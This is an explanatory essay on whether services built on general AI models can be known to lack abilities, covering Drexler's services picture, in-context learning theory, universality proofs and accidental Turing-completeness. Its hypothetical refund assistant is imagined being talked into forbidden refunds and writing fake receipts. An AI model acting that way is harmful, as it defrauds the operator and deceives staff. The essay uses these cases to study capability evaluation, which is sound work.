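# Capabilities Found After Training in General AI Models, and What a Service Built on Them Can Be Known to Do

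## What the services picture said a service could and could not do

An AI service is an AI system that someone offers for a defined task, such as translating a page or sorting insurance claims. Ten years ago, builders usually collected examples of the task and trained a model on them. Many now start from a general model, also called a foundation model, which one developer trains on broad data and many others adapt to their own purposes. Customer-support assistants, coding tools and tutoring programs often run on the same few models.

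General models do things nobody specified, and people have found some of these abilities only after release, by rewording a request or connecting the model to other software. A firm that sells a service for one task may therefore not know what else the service will do when a customer asks. In 2019, before general language models were well known, there was a serious argument that this problem would mostly not arise.

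The services picture comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length technical report that Eric Drexler wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He proposed looking at what AI systems do for people, in contrast to a picture then common in discussions of AI risk, in which advanced AI arrives as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. He defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation system takes in a text, returns a translation and stops.

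Drexler expected services of this kind to multiply until they covered nearly every task, including building new services, and he called the result "comprehensive AI services". In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 EA Global talk, he explained that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The collection as a whole would be general without any single system in it needing to be.

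Each service would come out of ordinary engineering. Drexler lists the steps as function definition, design and implementation, testing and validation, deployment, feedback from use, and upgrades, though in practice they loop and overlap. Because the function is defined first, testers know what to test. The process also separates learning from use, since developers do the training and can then release fixed software that behaves as it did in the laboratory. Drexler thought stable products made for specific purposes would be well suited to extensive testing before release.

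This sort of testing shows whether a system does its job, but it can't show that the system does nothing else, since nobody can test for everything else. Drexler therefore gave two separate arguments for that second claim.

### Why off-task abilities should be missing

One of Drexler's arguments, based on efficiency, was that strong optimization for a bounded task narrows what a system can do, contrary to a common worry in AI safety that it makes a system more capable in every direction. Engineers who push a design hard towards one purpose strip out whatever serves another, which is why a race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. By the same reasoning, an efficient translation system will never be able to plan a vehicle's path, nor will an efficient path planner be able to translate.

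Drexler makes the case in words, but a little algebra shows what it depends on. Suppose a developer looks for the system $\theta$ that maximizes

$$V(\theta) = P(\theta) - \lambda\, C(\theta)$$

where $P$ is performance on the task, $C$ is the computing resources that the system uses and $\lambda$ is the price the developer puts on those resources. Take an ability that adds $p$ to task performance and $c$ to resource use. Optimization keeps it if $p > \lambda c$ and drops it if $p < \lambda c$. For a truly off-task ability $p$ is zero, so any real cost is enough to get rid of it. No training process reaches the exact maximum, though Drexler held that even approximate optimization constrains a system strongly. He also noted that $\lambda$ need not match market prices. A developer who wants a narrow system can charge more for computation than it really costs.

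Drexler's other argument was that developers can know a good deal about the scope of a neural network's knowledge from what went into it, even though people usually can't read off what it has learned from the numbers inside it. Information missing from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs, he argued. A system can infer some things beyond its inputs, but nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. He made a similar argument about skills. The range of a system's competencies may be fuzzy, he wrote, but competencies far from its task focus "will be reliably absent", such as theorem proving in a vision system or vehicle guidance in a translation system.

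This claim is attractive to anyone who has to vouch for a product, because they can apply it without looking inside the network. But it depends heavily on the word "far", and Drexler gives no way to measure how far apart two tasks are. Translating and steering are clearly far apart when one system learns from pairs of sentences and the other from driving data. It is much less clear how far translation is from summarizing, or from answering questions about the text, when all three take in words and return words.

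Both arguments require training that narrows the system to a task. The argument about resource use also requires a real penalty for extra abilities. Drexler allowed that a system trained to serve other systems might perform unknown tasks, but not ones that were both resource-intensive and irrelevant to its purpose. So the system could still have unknown abilities that use few resources or help with its task. He also expected researchers to keep finding surprising behaviour, and he listed further ways to constrain a system at its boundaries, by limiting the information and resources that reach it.

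Drexler argued at length that a service's task can be bounded without limiting what the system knows about the world, and his example was again translation. To translate well across all subjects, a system needs some grasp of human motives, sport, cultural references and technical fields, so developers have good reason to train it on broad text. Google's translation system of the time learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a version with 278 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) handled twelve language pairs at close to the quality of the best models for single pairs. However much such a system knows, it still only turns one string of text into another. The training data, the objective and the limits on resources defined the task implicitly, so nobody had to write a formal definition of translation.

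Drexler left open how many other tasks are like this. His example also makes the case rely less on the information argument and more on how the system was trained. Once a translation system knows history and molecular biology, that argument no longer shows that it lacks the means to answer questions about them. The remaining obstacle is that its developers trained it only to produce translations.

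### What general models changed

A general model starts with a different kind of training. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, foundation models are made by deep learning and self-supervised learning on vast amounts of data, and the ChatGPT models are fine-tuned versions of two of them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In self-supervised learning, the correct answers come from the data itself. For text, the model usually predicts the next fragment of a word in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the model's parameters. It repeats this across a very large body of writing. Developers call this stage pretraining. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on chosen examples, such as helpful answers to questions.

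Pretraining teaches a model to continue any text. The text includes proofs, recipes, court judgments, computer programs and arguments between strangers, and training favors any ability that helps predict them. In the notation above, $p$ is above zero for almost every skill that leaves traces in writing. Drexler's information argument then gives almost no assurance, because hardly any subject is missing from the inputs. Models of this kind can also take on a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning.

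In his 2019 report, Drexler considered whether one system might learn a comprehensive range of very different tasks by end-to-end training. He doubted it, because researchers were then struggling to transfer learning even between similar games. The report predated GPT-2, the OpenAI language model that first drew wide attention to this approach. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique posted more than four years later (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services), identifies the neglect of foundation models as the report's main gap. Training a new model from scratch for each task made sense while training was cheap, but it is very wasteful at the scale of current models.

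The critique illustrates the point with invented figures. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The two routes cost the same for a single task, but for ten tasks the separate route costs $10 trillion and the shared route $1.009 trillion. Savings like this push builders towards a common base model, and the critique adds that problems in the base model may then carry over to everything built on it. Abilities should carry over in the same way.

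Cost still gives builders a reason to make smaller systems. A large model is expensive every time it runs, and the critique expects builders to compress an adapted model as far as the task allows. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), a paper on AI agents in business, also says that the designer of a specific application has reason to depend less on large models, because users pay the fees and running costs. But a small system may still be broad, and the cost argument holds only if smaller systems are also narrow.

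Drexler has revisited the question several times, including in 2023, after GPT-4, when he reviewed his report section by section. He conceded that he had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, and that language models had shown how a single general technology can provide many distinct ones. He did not think this invalidated the services picture, because builders still focus a general model on a role through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by scored trial and error) and prompts that set the context. In his view, general capabilities can support such roles and even make specialization easier. He judged uses of language models at the time to be consistent with the section that contains the "reliably absent" claim.

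That verdict seems too generous. He is right that a general model can fill a focused role, as the spread of products built on such models shows. But the 2019 claim was that the translator would lack the vehicle-guidance skill. A general model instructed to translate still has whatever other skills pretraining gave it, and the instructions affect only whether it uses them. One reader, replying under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, went further and said that GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's writing had led people to expect.

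His later essays put more weight on economics. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) argues that the cost of training grows roughly with the square of a model's size, because a larger model also needs proportionally more text. The computation used to train one model of 500 billion parameters could train 100 models of 50 billion or 10,000 models of 5 billion, and the small ones would do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar. He argues that general models have won so far because the knowledge needed for specialized ones, such as cardiology or materials, sits in hospitals and engineering departments, far from the companies that train models, and capital was cheaper than coordinating all those people. He expects AI tools to lower that barrier, after which large models would mostly direct specialized models, and generality would become a specialized role. In a note at the end, he admits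 that he "had no idea" in 2019 how strong and general language models would become.

He may turn out to be right about where the industry is going, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also argues for specialization over generality. But two details in his 2025 essay count against the old conclusion about what a service can do. First, the specialists he describes mostly begin as general models that experts fine-tune. He writes that fine-tuning overlays a specialized skill on a model, and nothing in the essay shows that it removes the model's other skills. Second, he cites a model of only 8 billion parameters with respectable results in both coding and mathematics, so even a small model can have abilities that a given service doesn't need. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back over two years of these essays, he emphasizes steering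 powerful systems through structured workflows. That could work even if no ability were reliably absent.

### A refund assistant

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to handle refund requests. Its operator pays for access to a general model, writes a page of instructions that includes the refund policy, and connects two tools, one that looks up an order and one that sends up to 100 euros back to the customer. Customers type into a chat window and the assistant answers in ordinary prose.

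The operator can write a specification, which states before use what inputs the assistant takes, what task it performs and how well it performs that task. Here the inputs are a customer's message and an order record, the task is to apply the policy, and the standard might be that the assistant agrees with an experienced clerk in 97 of 100 test cases. Even if all of this is true, the specification leaves out everything else the assistant might do.

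A capability is something a system does reliably under stated conditions, and the conditions are part of the claim. "It can handle refunds" is too vague to check. A checkable claim is that the assistant reaches the clerk's decision 97 times in 100 when it has the policy in its prompt, the order record and a single attempt at each case. The figure will probably fall without the order record, and it may rise if the assistant makes three attempts and takes a vote among them.

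The same trained parameters, called weights, may also support writing a working computer program, arguing a point of contract law or composing a fake receipt good enough to fool the shop's own staff. A latent capability is one that the weights support but that ordinary use or testing has not shown. If no customer had ever asked for a fake receipt, the shop's logs would not show whether the model could write one. The term is easy to misuse, because the existence of the ability is a guess until somebody demonstrates it under stated conditions.

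Exposed capability is what a user of a particular service can get the system to do, given its tools, output format and access rules, and it can differ from what the model can do. A customer who asks for a program may well get one if the assistant replies in free prose, but not if the operator allows only three outputs (approve, refuse, pass to a clerk), even though the weights are the same. A service can also do more than the model alone. The general model cannot pay anybody until it is connected to the payment tool, and then a persuasive customer might talk it into a refund that the policy forbids. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a paper on AI risk, makes the same distinction between a model and a deployed service, because memory, autonomy and access to resources depend on the larger system and cannot be inferred from the model's generality.

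Engineers call the software in that arrangement a scaffold or harness. It supplies the model with context, tools and memory, and retries failed steps. In the shop's case, it fetches the order, keeps track of the conversation and passes on the payment instruction. Elicitation means getting a model to perform its best on a task through better prompts, better tools, repeated attempts or light fine-tuning. A tester the shop hires for a week does this deliberately, while thousands of customers do some of it by accident and a few do it on purpose.

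The model's developer has probably also published a list of intended uses, with others marked out of scope. Customer support may well be among the intended uses. The operator can learn from the list which uses the developer is prepared to endorse, but not what the model's weights can support or what a customer of this particular shop can get out of them.

The builder of Drexler's translation system could have said with some confidence, based on the training data and the cost of computation, that the system would not steer a car. The refund assistant's operator can't rule out abilities that way and needs other evidence. Some of it is theoretical and concerns whether a system that learns from its prompt could have a complete list of abilities at all. Earlier technologies with uses that their makers missed may offer some guidance. Experiments can vary the prompt and the scaffold while holding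 the model fixed, testers can probe the model before release, and logs and case reports show what people got out of it afterwards. The operator could also narrow the service and measure what still gets through. It is an open question how much of this evidence would let the operator say that the assistant lacks a particular ability or that no customer can reach it.

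## Why a model that learns from its prompt has no complete list of abilities

The refund assistant's operator might ask the model's developer for a list of everything the model can do, to check for anything unwelcome. Makers of ordinary software can usually supply something like this because somebody wrote each function. The developer of a general model can't, even with more testing time, because a customer can write a prompt that sets a task that did not exist before.

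### A task taught in three lines

Suppose a customer types "sparrow: tib", "salmon: vosh" and "eagle: tib" on three lines, and then "trout:" on a fourth. A capable model will very probably answer "vosh". Both labels are invented, so we can assume no training text connects them with animals.

The software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The first line of the prompt, which labels a sparrow "tib", fits almost any rule, including one that calls everything "tib". After the second line, which labels a salmon "vosh", the rule could still be about length, since "sparrow" has seven letters and "salmon" has six. The third line makes that unlikely,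 because "eagle" is shorter than both and is a "tib". The simplest remaining rule is that birds are "tib" and fish are "vosh". The model can apply it to trout only because it learned in pretraining that trout are fish.

The weights stay the same, so the new rule disappears when the conversation ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, compares this to long-term memory loss, and adds that in-context learning works when the model already has enough knowledge to generalize from the examples. The three lines also leave some cases open. A penguin is a bird that swims, and the prompt doesn't specify whether the rule is about kinds of animal or how they move. The model's answer will depend on which rule its training made more natural, so even the customer who invented the task has not fully specified it.

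The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The researchers tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as fit in its window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with many. They also made up tasks that were unlikely to be in the training data, such as removing stray symbols from a word, and found that larger models gained more from the examples. GPT-3 still struggled with some standard tests, including one on whether a statement follows from a passage.

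In a footnote, the paper leaves open whether the model in these cases learns a new task from scratch while it runs or recognizes a pattern from its training. If it only recognizes patterns, the training data might in principle contain a complete list of its abilities, but if it learns new tasks, the data would not.

### Counting the cases

A program with 20 yes/no inputs has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible cases. At a thousand cases per second, a tester can run all of them in under 18 minutes, and the resulting table is a complete specification of what the program does.

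Now take a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The number of possible prompts is

$$50{,}000^{1000} \approx 10^{4699}.$$

A tester who had run a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered about $4 \times 10^{26}$ of them.

A large number of possible inputs makes a system hard to specify only when no short rule covers them. A calculator that adds two 20-digit numbers has about $10^{40}$ possible inputs, but one sentence specifies it because the same rule covers every input. With a general model, the prompt also determines the rule. If a customer names 20 animals and gives each one of two labels, there are about a million ways to assign the labels, and each is a different task. Most of these assignments follow no pattern, so the model can do those tasks only by looking up the answers in the prompt.

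Nobody can list every task that such a model can learn from its prompt. A developer could give a finite list of task families, such as "sorts things by a rule that the user gives", but it would be too vague to tell the operator which rules the model can learn, from how many examples, and how reliably. Those details depend on how in-context learning works.

### Recognizing a task or learning one

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) develops the recognition view in detail. In this account, each training document has a hidden concept that governs which words tend to follow which. For example, a short biography usually runs from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model must infer what sort of document it is reading. A prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian"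 and "Marie Curie was" doesn't look like a real biography, because "German" is seldom the word before "Mahatma Gandhi". The model can still infer the concept the examples share, and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

Bayesian inference means updating the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. Here the hypotheses are concepts, and the model's prediction is an average over them:

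$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

Each example in the prompt shifts the weight on the concepts. Suppose an example is typically $k$ times as probable under the intended concept as under a rival. After $n$ examples, the odds in favor of the intended concept are

$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times k^n.$$

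If an unusual task starts at odds of a million to one against, and each example multiplies the odds by $k = 20$, four examples multiply them by 160,000, which leaves them at about six to one against. A fifth example brings them to about three to one in favor. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction approaches the best possible as examples accumulate, provided each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away. They also trained small networks on synthetic documents built this way, and the networks learned in context.

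The proof assumes that the intended concept belongs to the family that the training documents came from, and that it starts with a probability above zero, because no number of examples can raise a probability of zero. On this account the model does have a boundary, but a family of concepts drawn from most of the world's writing is enormous, and nobody has a list of its members. The family presumably includes the concept "made-up labels stand for categories", in which case "tib" and "vosh" are inside the boundary even though the words are new.

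The other main account holds that a trained transformer, the network design behind current language models, runs a small learning algorithm of its own while it reads the prompt. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, and then asks what goes with 4. A standard way to fit a line $y = wx$ is gradient descent, which starts from a guess and changes it in the direction that reduces the error. Starting from $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.2, the first step gives

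$$w = 0.2 \sum_i x_i y_i = 0.2\,(1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 6) = 3,$$

so the prediction for 4 is 12. The same prediction can be written as

$$\hat{y} = 0.2 \sum_i (x_i \cdot 4)\, y_i = 0.2\,(4 \cdot 3 + 8 \cdot 6) = 12.$$

After one step of gradient descent on the examples in a prompt, a model's prediction can be a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the question. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, computes sums of this kind, at least in its simplest (linear) form. One layer can therefore take one step of gradient descent on the examples, and later layers can take more, while the transformer's weights stay fixed.

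*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) argues that trained transformers learn from their prompts by gradient descent, and that deep ones use an accelerated version. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers trained on linear regression can emulate both gradient descent and ridge regression, a related method that discourages large coefficients. The details are disputed, and *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster algorithm that also accounts for the curvature of the error.

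If a model has learned a general way of learning, it could pick up tasks that no training document contained, limited only by what its internal algorithm can fit. But most of the evidence comes from transformers that researchers trained on random regression problems, such as those in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023). Even there, showing that a network could implement an algorithm does not show that training will find it. A model trained on web pages and books may learn from its prompt differently.

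The two accounts also overlap. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor and still generalized to classes of function absent from pretraining. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence against the Bayesian account in real language models, which appear to break a rule that any Bayesian learner must obey when the order of the data doesn't matter. The rule is that if the learner draws an imaginary next data point from its own predictions and updates on it, its forecast should on average stay the same.

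*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, still calls the mechanism of in-context learning an open question. *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* (2026) warns that an earlier theory built on a linear model may not fit existing language models. *Nested Learning* (2025) notes that most of the theory covers only transformers trained to predict the next token, while the 2020 definition applies to any language model.

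Neither account gives the operator a complete list of abilities. In one, what the model can learn from its prompt is limited by a probability distribution over concepts, and in the other, by what an algorithm inside the network can do. Nobody can yet determine either limit from a commercial model's weights.

### One network for every computable function

A more ambitious theoretical result concerns what a prompt could do in the best case. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. A function is computable if a Turing machine can compute it, which is an idealized computer with a simple set of rules and unlimited memory. In their notation, for every computable function $\varphi$ there is a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ such that, for every input $x$,

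$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))\big) = \varphi(x).$$

The same network $\Gamma$ computes every computable function, and each function has a single prompt that works for all inputs. The network can't have memorized all these functions, since there are infinitely many of them and the network is finite.

The proof works by writing a program into the prompt. Qiu and colleagues designed a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones and a handful of instructions: move left or right on a tape, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds 0 (or 1), and halt. Five instructions are enough to flip one bit: "if the cell holds 1, jump to the fourth instruction", "write 1", "halt", "write 0" and "halt". The program is written in the prompt with an alphabet of 23 tokens, so a jump of three places forward becomes three plus signs.

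The network then executes the program by writing down each step, and this record is its only memory. To read the current cell, it adds up the recorded moves to work out where the tape head is, then uses attention to find an earlier step at which the head was in the same place. The input is supplied as a fake record of earlier steps in which the machine wrote it on the tape. After the halt instruction, the network prints the answer between two markers. The overhead is modest, since a computation that takes $t$ steps on a Turing machine needs at most on the order of $t \log t$ written steps.

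Qiu and colleagues chose the weights of this network by hand so that it would follow the machine's instructions. They did not show that training on text produces such weights. They also replaced the usual soft attention with a version that attends only to the best match, and assumed exact arithmetic, with precision that grows as the computation gets longer.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most proofs of this sort describe a family of ever-larger systems instead of one deployed model. A real model has a fixed context window and fixed precision, while the proof by Qiu and colleagues lets both grow with the length of the computation. Cui and colleagues compare such a family to a series of electronic circuits. For any program with a time limit, engineers could build a circuit for inputs of length 10, a bigger one for length 11 and so on, but none of these circuits would be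 a universal computer.

One result is about a trained model, gemini-1.5-pro-001, which Google released publicly. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, 2024) wrote a prompt containing the rules of a small universal system. The system reads the two symbols at the front of a queue, adds one or two symbols at the back, and removes the first symbol from the front. It has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. They tested the model on all 2,027 cases with randomness switched off, and it returned the right output every time. It follows that the model, inside a loop that manages the queue, can carry out any computation.

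The model does less here than the conclusion suggests, because it looks up one rule at a time in a table the researchers supplied, while the loop keeps the memory. The loop puts the model's output at the back of a queue, whereas in ordinary use the output goes right after the text the model has just read. Schuurmans and colleagues show that the ability to compute anything also depends on the 16 rules that add two symbols, since without them the queue can never grow.

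### What Rice's theorem adds

If a prompted model can run any program, Rice's theorem seems to apply to it. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no method can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could correctly report, for any program, whether it ever prints a fake receipt. Given a program P, one could write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and prints a fake receipt when P finishes. The checker's report on the new program would then reveal whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing had already proved that no method can determine this for every program.

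Rice's theorem has less bearing on a deployed model than it seems to, because it applies to programs with unlimited memory. A model with fixed weights, a fixed window, fixed precision and no randomness can be in only finitely many states, so a checker could in principle go through all of them. Cui and colleagues prove a version of this for a common arrangement in which the model summarizes older text when its window fills up. However long such a system runs, it has only the power of a machine with constant memory, so it can't compare two strings of arbitrary length or check arbitrarily long additions. But the paper's upper bound on the number of states grows exponentially with the memory needed to simulate the model. The obstacle to a complete check of the refund assistant is the size of a number like $10^{4699}$, not undecidability.

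The scaffold can change this. Cui and colleagues show that, with the same weights, a system that appends its output to a queue has as much computational power as a machine whose memory grows in proportion to the input. If the system can also read and write external memory without limit, or run Python programs, it becomes universal, and Rice's theorem applies to an idealized version of it. The model hardly matters in the Python case because the interpreter is already universal.

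The theorem also doesn't prevent us from proving things about a particular program. If the shop's software lets through only the three fixed outputs (approve, refuse, pass to a clerk), we can prove, without examining the model, that the assistant will never show a customer a fake receipt.

### From universal to unspecifiable

These results show that a prompted model is universal in principle, but it doesn't follow that nobody can specify it in practice. Schuurmans and colleagues show that, with the same kind of loop, even a table that predicts the next symbol from the previous three can simulate any Turing machine if someone fills it in suitably, and nobody would worry that such a table has hidden abilities. They also conjecture that almost any transformer with random weights is already universal and that training only makes its behavior understandable to people. If they are right, universality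 doesn't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. Other simple systems are universal too, including some ordinary software that nobody designed as a computer.

In all these constructions, the prompt or the table contains the program. A customer who wants the refund assistant to fold a protein this way must first write out a protein-folding algorithm, so the customer already has the ability and is only using the shop's computing time, though the operator may care about the bill. Latent capabilities are worrying because the model supplies the skill. A customer types "write a receipt from this shop for 80 euros", and the model fills in the rest from what it learned about receipts in training. We can't infer from the universality theorems how often this happens.

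A more modest argument, which does not rely on Turing machines, rules out a complete list in practice, though skeptics have some replies to it. Pretraining gives the model many skills and a way to select or combine them based on the text it is given. That text can be almost anything, and nobody has a way to describe the skills without trying them.

A fixed context window makes the number of possible prompts finite, and the operator can reduce it further by limiting the length of messages. Yet even a limit of 20 tokens leaves about $10^{94}$ possible messages. Length limits make a complete table possible only when they are extreme, as in the Gemini experiment, where each step depended on two symbols and the researchers could check every rule. A shop could test all 100,000 cases of a refund form with five menus of ten options each, but it would lose the free conversation that was its reason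 for using a general model.

A better reply is that learned priors favor familiar tasks. Most of the $10^{4699}$ prompts are gibberish, and most of the rest ask for ordinary things. Models also fail to follow their prompts in ways that theories of ideal learners would not predict. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study models that can infer a rule from the prompt but then give answers that are unfaithful to the evidence in it. They find that a model can internally represent the role of a piece of text without that role reliably constraining what the model writes. So it would be wrong to assume that a model does whatever its prompt describes.

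Priors could also provide a measure of how far apart two tasks are, which Drexler's account lacked. On the Bayesian account, a task is far from the model's habits if the prompt must contain a lot of evidence before the model performs it. But in the example above, five lines were enough to overcome odds of a million to one, so a determined customer can get the model to perform an unfamiliar task by typing a little more. Xie and colleagues could state the prior for their synthetic documents because they had built it, but the refund assistant's operator cannot state the prior of the model behind the service. Also, many of the tasks that an operator would want to exclude, such as writing receipts or legal threats, are familiar ones.

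### Specifying over expected uses

The most useful reply gives up on covering every input. Instead of a claim about all prompts, the operator makes a claim about prompts drawn from some distribution $D$, such as the messages that customers of this shop normally send:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\text{the assistant handles } x \text{ acceptably}\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Xie and colleagues also measure success as the expected error over prompts drawn from a given distribution. The shop's standard of 97 cases in 100 has this form with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, if the test cases resemble real ones.

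People vouch for most complicated things, including the work of clerks, by checking a sample. A random sample doesn't need to be larger when there are more possible prompts. If the operator takes 400 customer messages at random and the assistant handles 388 of them properly, the true rate is probably within about two percentage points of 97%, whether there are a million possible messages or $10^{4699}$.

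As with the product testing Drexler relied on, though, a good result is weak evidence about what else the assistant does. Suppose one message in 10,000 asks for a fake receipt, and the assistant writes a convincing one every time. The random sample of 400 will most likely contain no such message, and the 97% figure will still be correct. The assistant's behavior can also change which messages it receives. If somebody posts a working request on a forum, the share of fake-receipt requests might rise to one in 50 within a week, and the operator's figure would then describe earlier messages rather than current ones.

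A customer who wants a fake receipt tries one wording after another until one works, rather than drawing a message at random. An average over $D$ can't show whether any prompt within that customer's reach will succeed. Testers can search for such prompts, and failing to find one gives some statistical evidence that none is within reach, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well they searched.

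## Simple systems that turned out to be able to compute anything

Long before general models existed, programmers were finding abilities that nobody had planned. In some of the best-documented cases, ordinary software or hardware turned out to be able to compute anything a general-purpose computer can, and the people who discovered this could usually prove it. In several cases, every part of the system worked exactly as its makers intended.

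These proofs show that simple systems are Turing-complete. *Proof Pearl*, Moore's software-checked proof about a simple model of a computer, describes a Turing-complete system as one that "can do anything a Turing machine can do". A Turing machine has a tape of cells that each hold a symbol. It also has a current state and a table of rules such as "in state 3, if the cell holds 0, write 1, move right and go to state 5". Some Turing machines can run any program, so a Turing-complete system can too, given enough time and memory. Like the proofs about prompted models, these proofs assume unlimited memory.

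### One instruction is enough

The x86 processors in most desktop computers have hundreds of instructions. One of them, mov, copies a value into a register (a small storage slot inside the processor) or from a register to memory. It cannot compare two values or choose what the program does next. Dolan showed in *mov is Turing-complete* (2013) that a program made of mov instructions, plus a single jump at the end that returns to the start, can simulate any Turing machine. The program needs the jump because a finite list of copies always finishes, while a Turing machine may run forever.

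The method depends on using values as addresses. Suppose registers A and B each hold a number, and the program has to find out whether the numbers are equal. It takes three copies:

| Step | If A is 500 and B is 600 | If A and B are both 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Store 0 at address A | Location 500 holds 0 | Location 500 holds 0 |
| Store 1 at address B | Location 600 holds 1, and 500 still holds 0 | Location 500 now holds 1 |
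| Read address A | The result is 0 | The result is 1 |

The program can use this result to choose between two symbols. It stores the old symbol at location 700 and a new symbol at 701, then reads the location numbered 700 plus the result. It gets the new symbol if A and B were equal and the old symbol if they were not.

Dolan gives every tape symbol its own address, so the program can compare symbols in this way. Suppose the current cell holds 0, and the rules for the current state are "if the cell holds 1, write 1 and move left" and "if the cell holds 0, write 1 and move right". The program checks one rule per pass. On the first pass, the comparison of 0 with 1 gives 0, so the program writes the old symbol back. It can't skip the move instructions, so it moves the current cell onto a stored list and takes it straight off again. On the next pass, the comparison gives 1, so the program writes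 the new symbol, moves right, and fetches the list of rules for the next state. When it runs out of rules, it reads an address that the system forbids, and the resulting crash halts it.

Dolan did not let the program write new instructions into its own memory and run them, because that would have made the result trivial. Domas (2015), in *The M/o/Vfuscator*, argued that any code can be rewritten using only mov instructions, and that an analyst would find the rewritten code very hard to reverse-engineer.

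The manual's description of mov is correct. Someone could memorize it and still not notice that three copies can compare two values, because the comparison comes from the order of the copies and the choice of addresses.

### Templates, page faults and card games

In the programming language C++, a template lets a programmer write one sorting routine and have the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, produce separate versions for numbers and text. Erwin Unruh wrote a program that made the compiler print prime numbers while compiling. Todd Veldhuizen then proved that templates can compute anything a computer can. Ubiety Lab's *C++ templates are Turing-complete*, a short companion to his paper, explains that the proof encodes a Turing machine in templates and shows that the compiler steps through its transitions. In *C++ Templates as Partial Evaluation*, Veldhuizen calls these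 abilities accidental and blames that for their awkward syntax. They became fairly popular anyway because they helped scientific programmers write general libraries that still ran fast.

The x86 page-fault mechanism can compute without completing any instructions. A processor uses tables to translate a program's addresses into locations in memory. If a table has no valid entry for an address, the processor raises a page fault and starts a routine called a handler to deal with it. In *The Page-Fault Weird Machine*, Bangert, Bratus and colleagues set up the tables so that the handler's own address was invalid and every fault led to another. At each fault the processor saves some of its state, which lowers a stored number by a fixed amount. If the number is already zero, a different kind of fault occurs and a different table entry applies. This gives a single operation that subtracts from a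 number, or jumps elsewhere if the number is zero, and they could build any computation from it. They demonstrated this by running the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, with 31 of these operations per cell.

Every table entry was well-formed, and the construction used only documented features. Bangert and colleagues also found that none of the emulators and tracing tools they used reproduced all of the hardware behavior involved. They thought this was because developers debug such tools mainly against popular operating systems rather than the hardware specification. A tool can therefore behave correctly on everything people normally run and still fail to reproduce other things the processor can do. The shop's random sample of 400 customer messages has the same weakness, because it mostly contains the kinds of messages customers usually send.

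The trading card game Magic: The Gathering is even less like what people think of as a computer. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) used its cards to build a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine. Creatures form the tape. A creature's type stands for the symbol, its size gives its distance from the cell the machine is reading, and its color shows which side of that cell it is on. One card weakens every creature by two points, which kills only the creature at the current cell. Other cards carry rules such as "whenever an Aetherborn dies, create a 2/2 white Sliver", which players produce by using cards that change printed text. These rules write the new symbol and set the direction. Further cards then enlarge the creatures on one side and shrink those on the other, which moves the tape.

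Churchill's earlier version of the Turing machine in Magic relied on players agreeing to use optional card effects. The 2019 version uses only mandatory effects, so neither player has a real decision to make. The first player wins if the Turing machine halts, and the game is a draw if it runs forever, so no algorithm can determine the outcome of every such game, even though all the moves are forced. The 60-card deck is legal in tournaments. Churchill and colleagues could not prove that a computer can always work out the next position in Magic, because they saw no way to do so without going through more than 20,000 cards.

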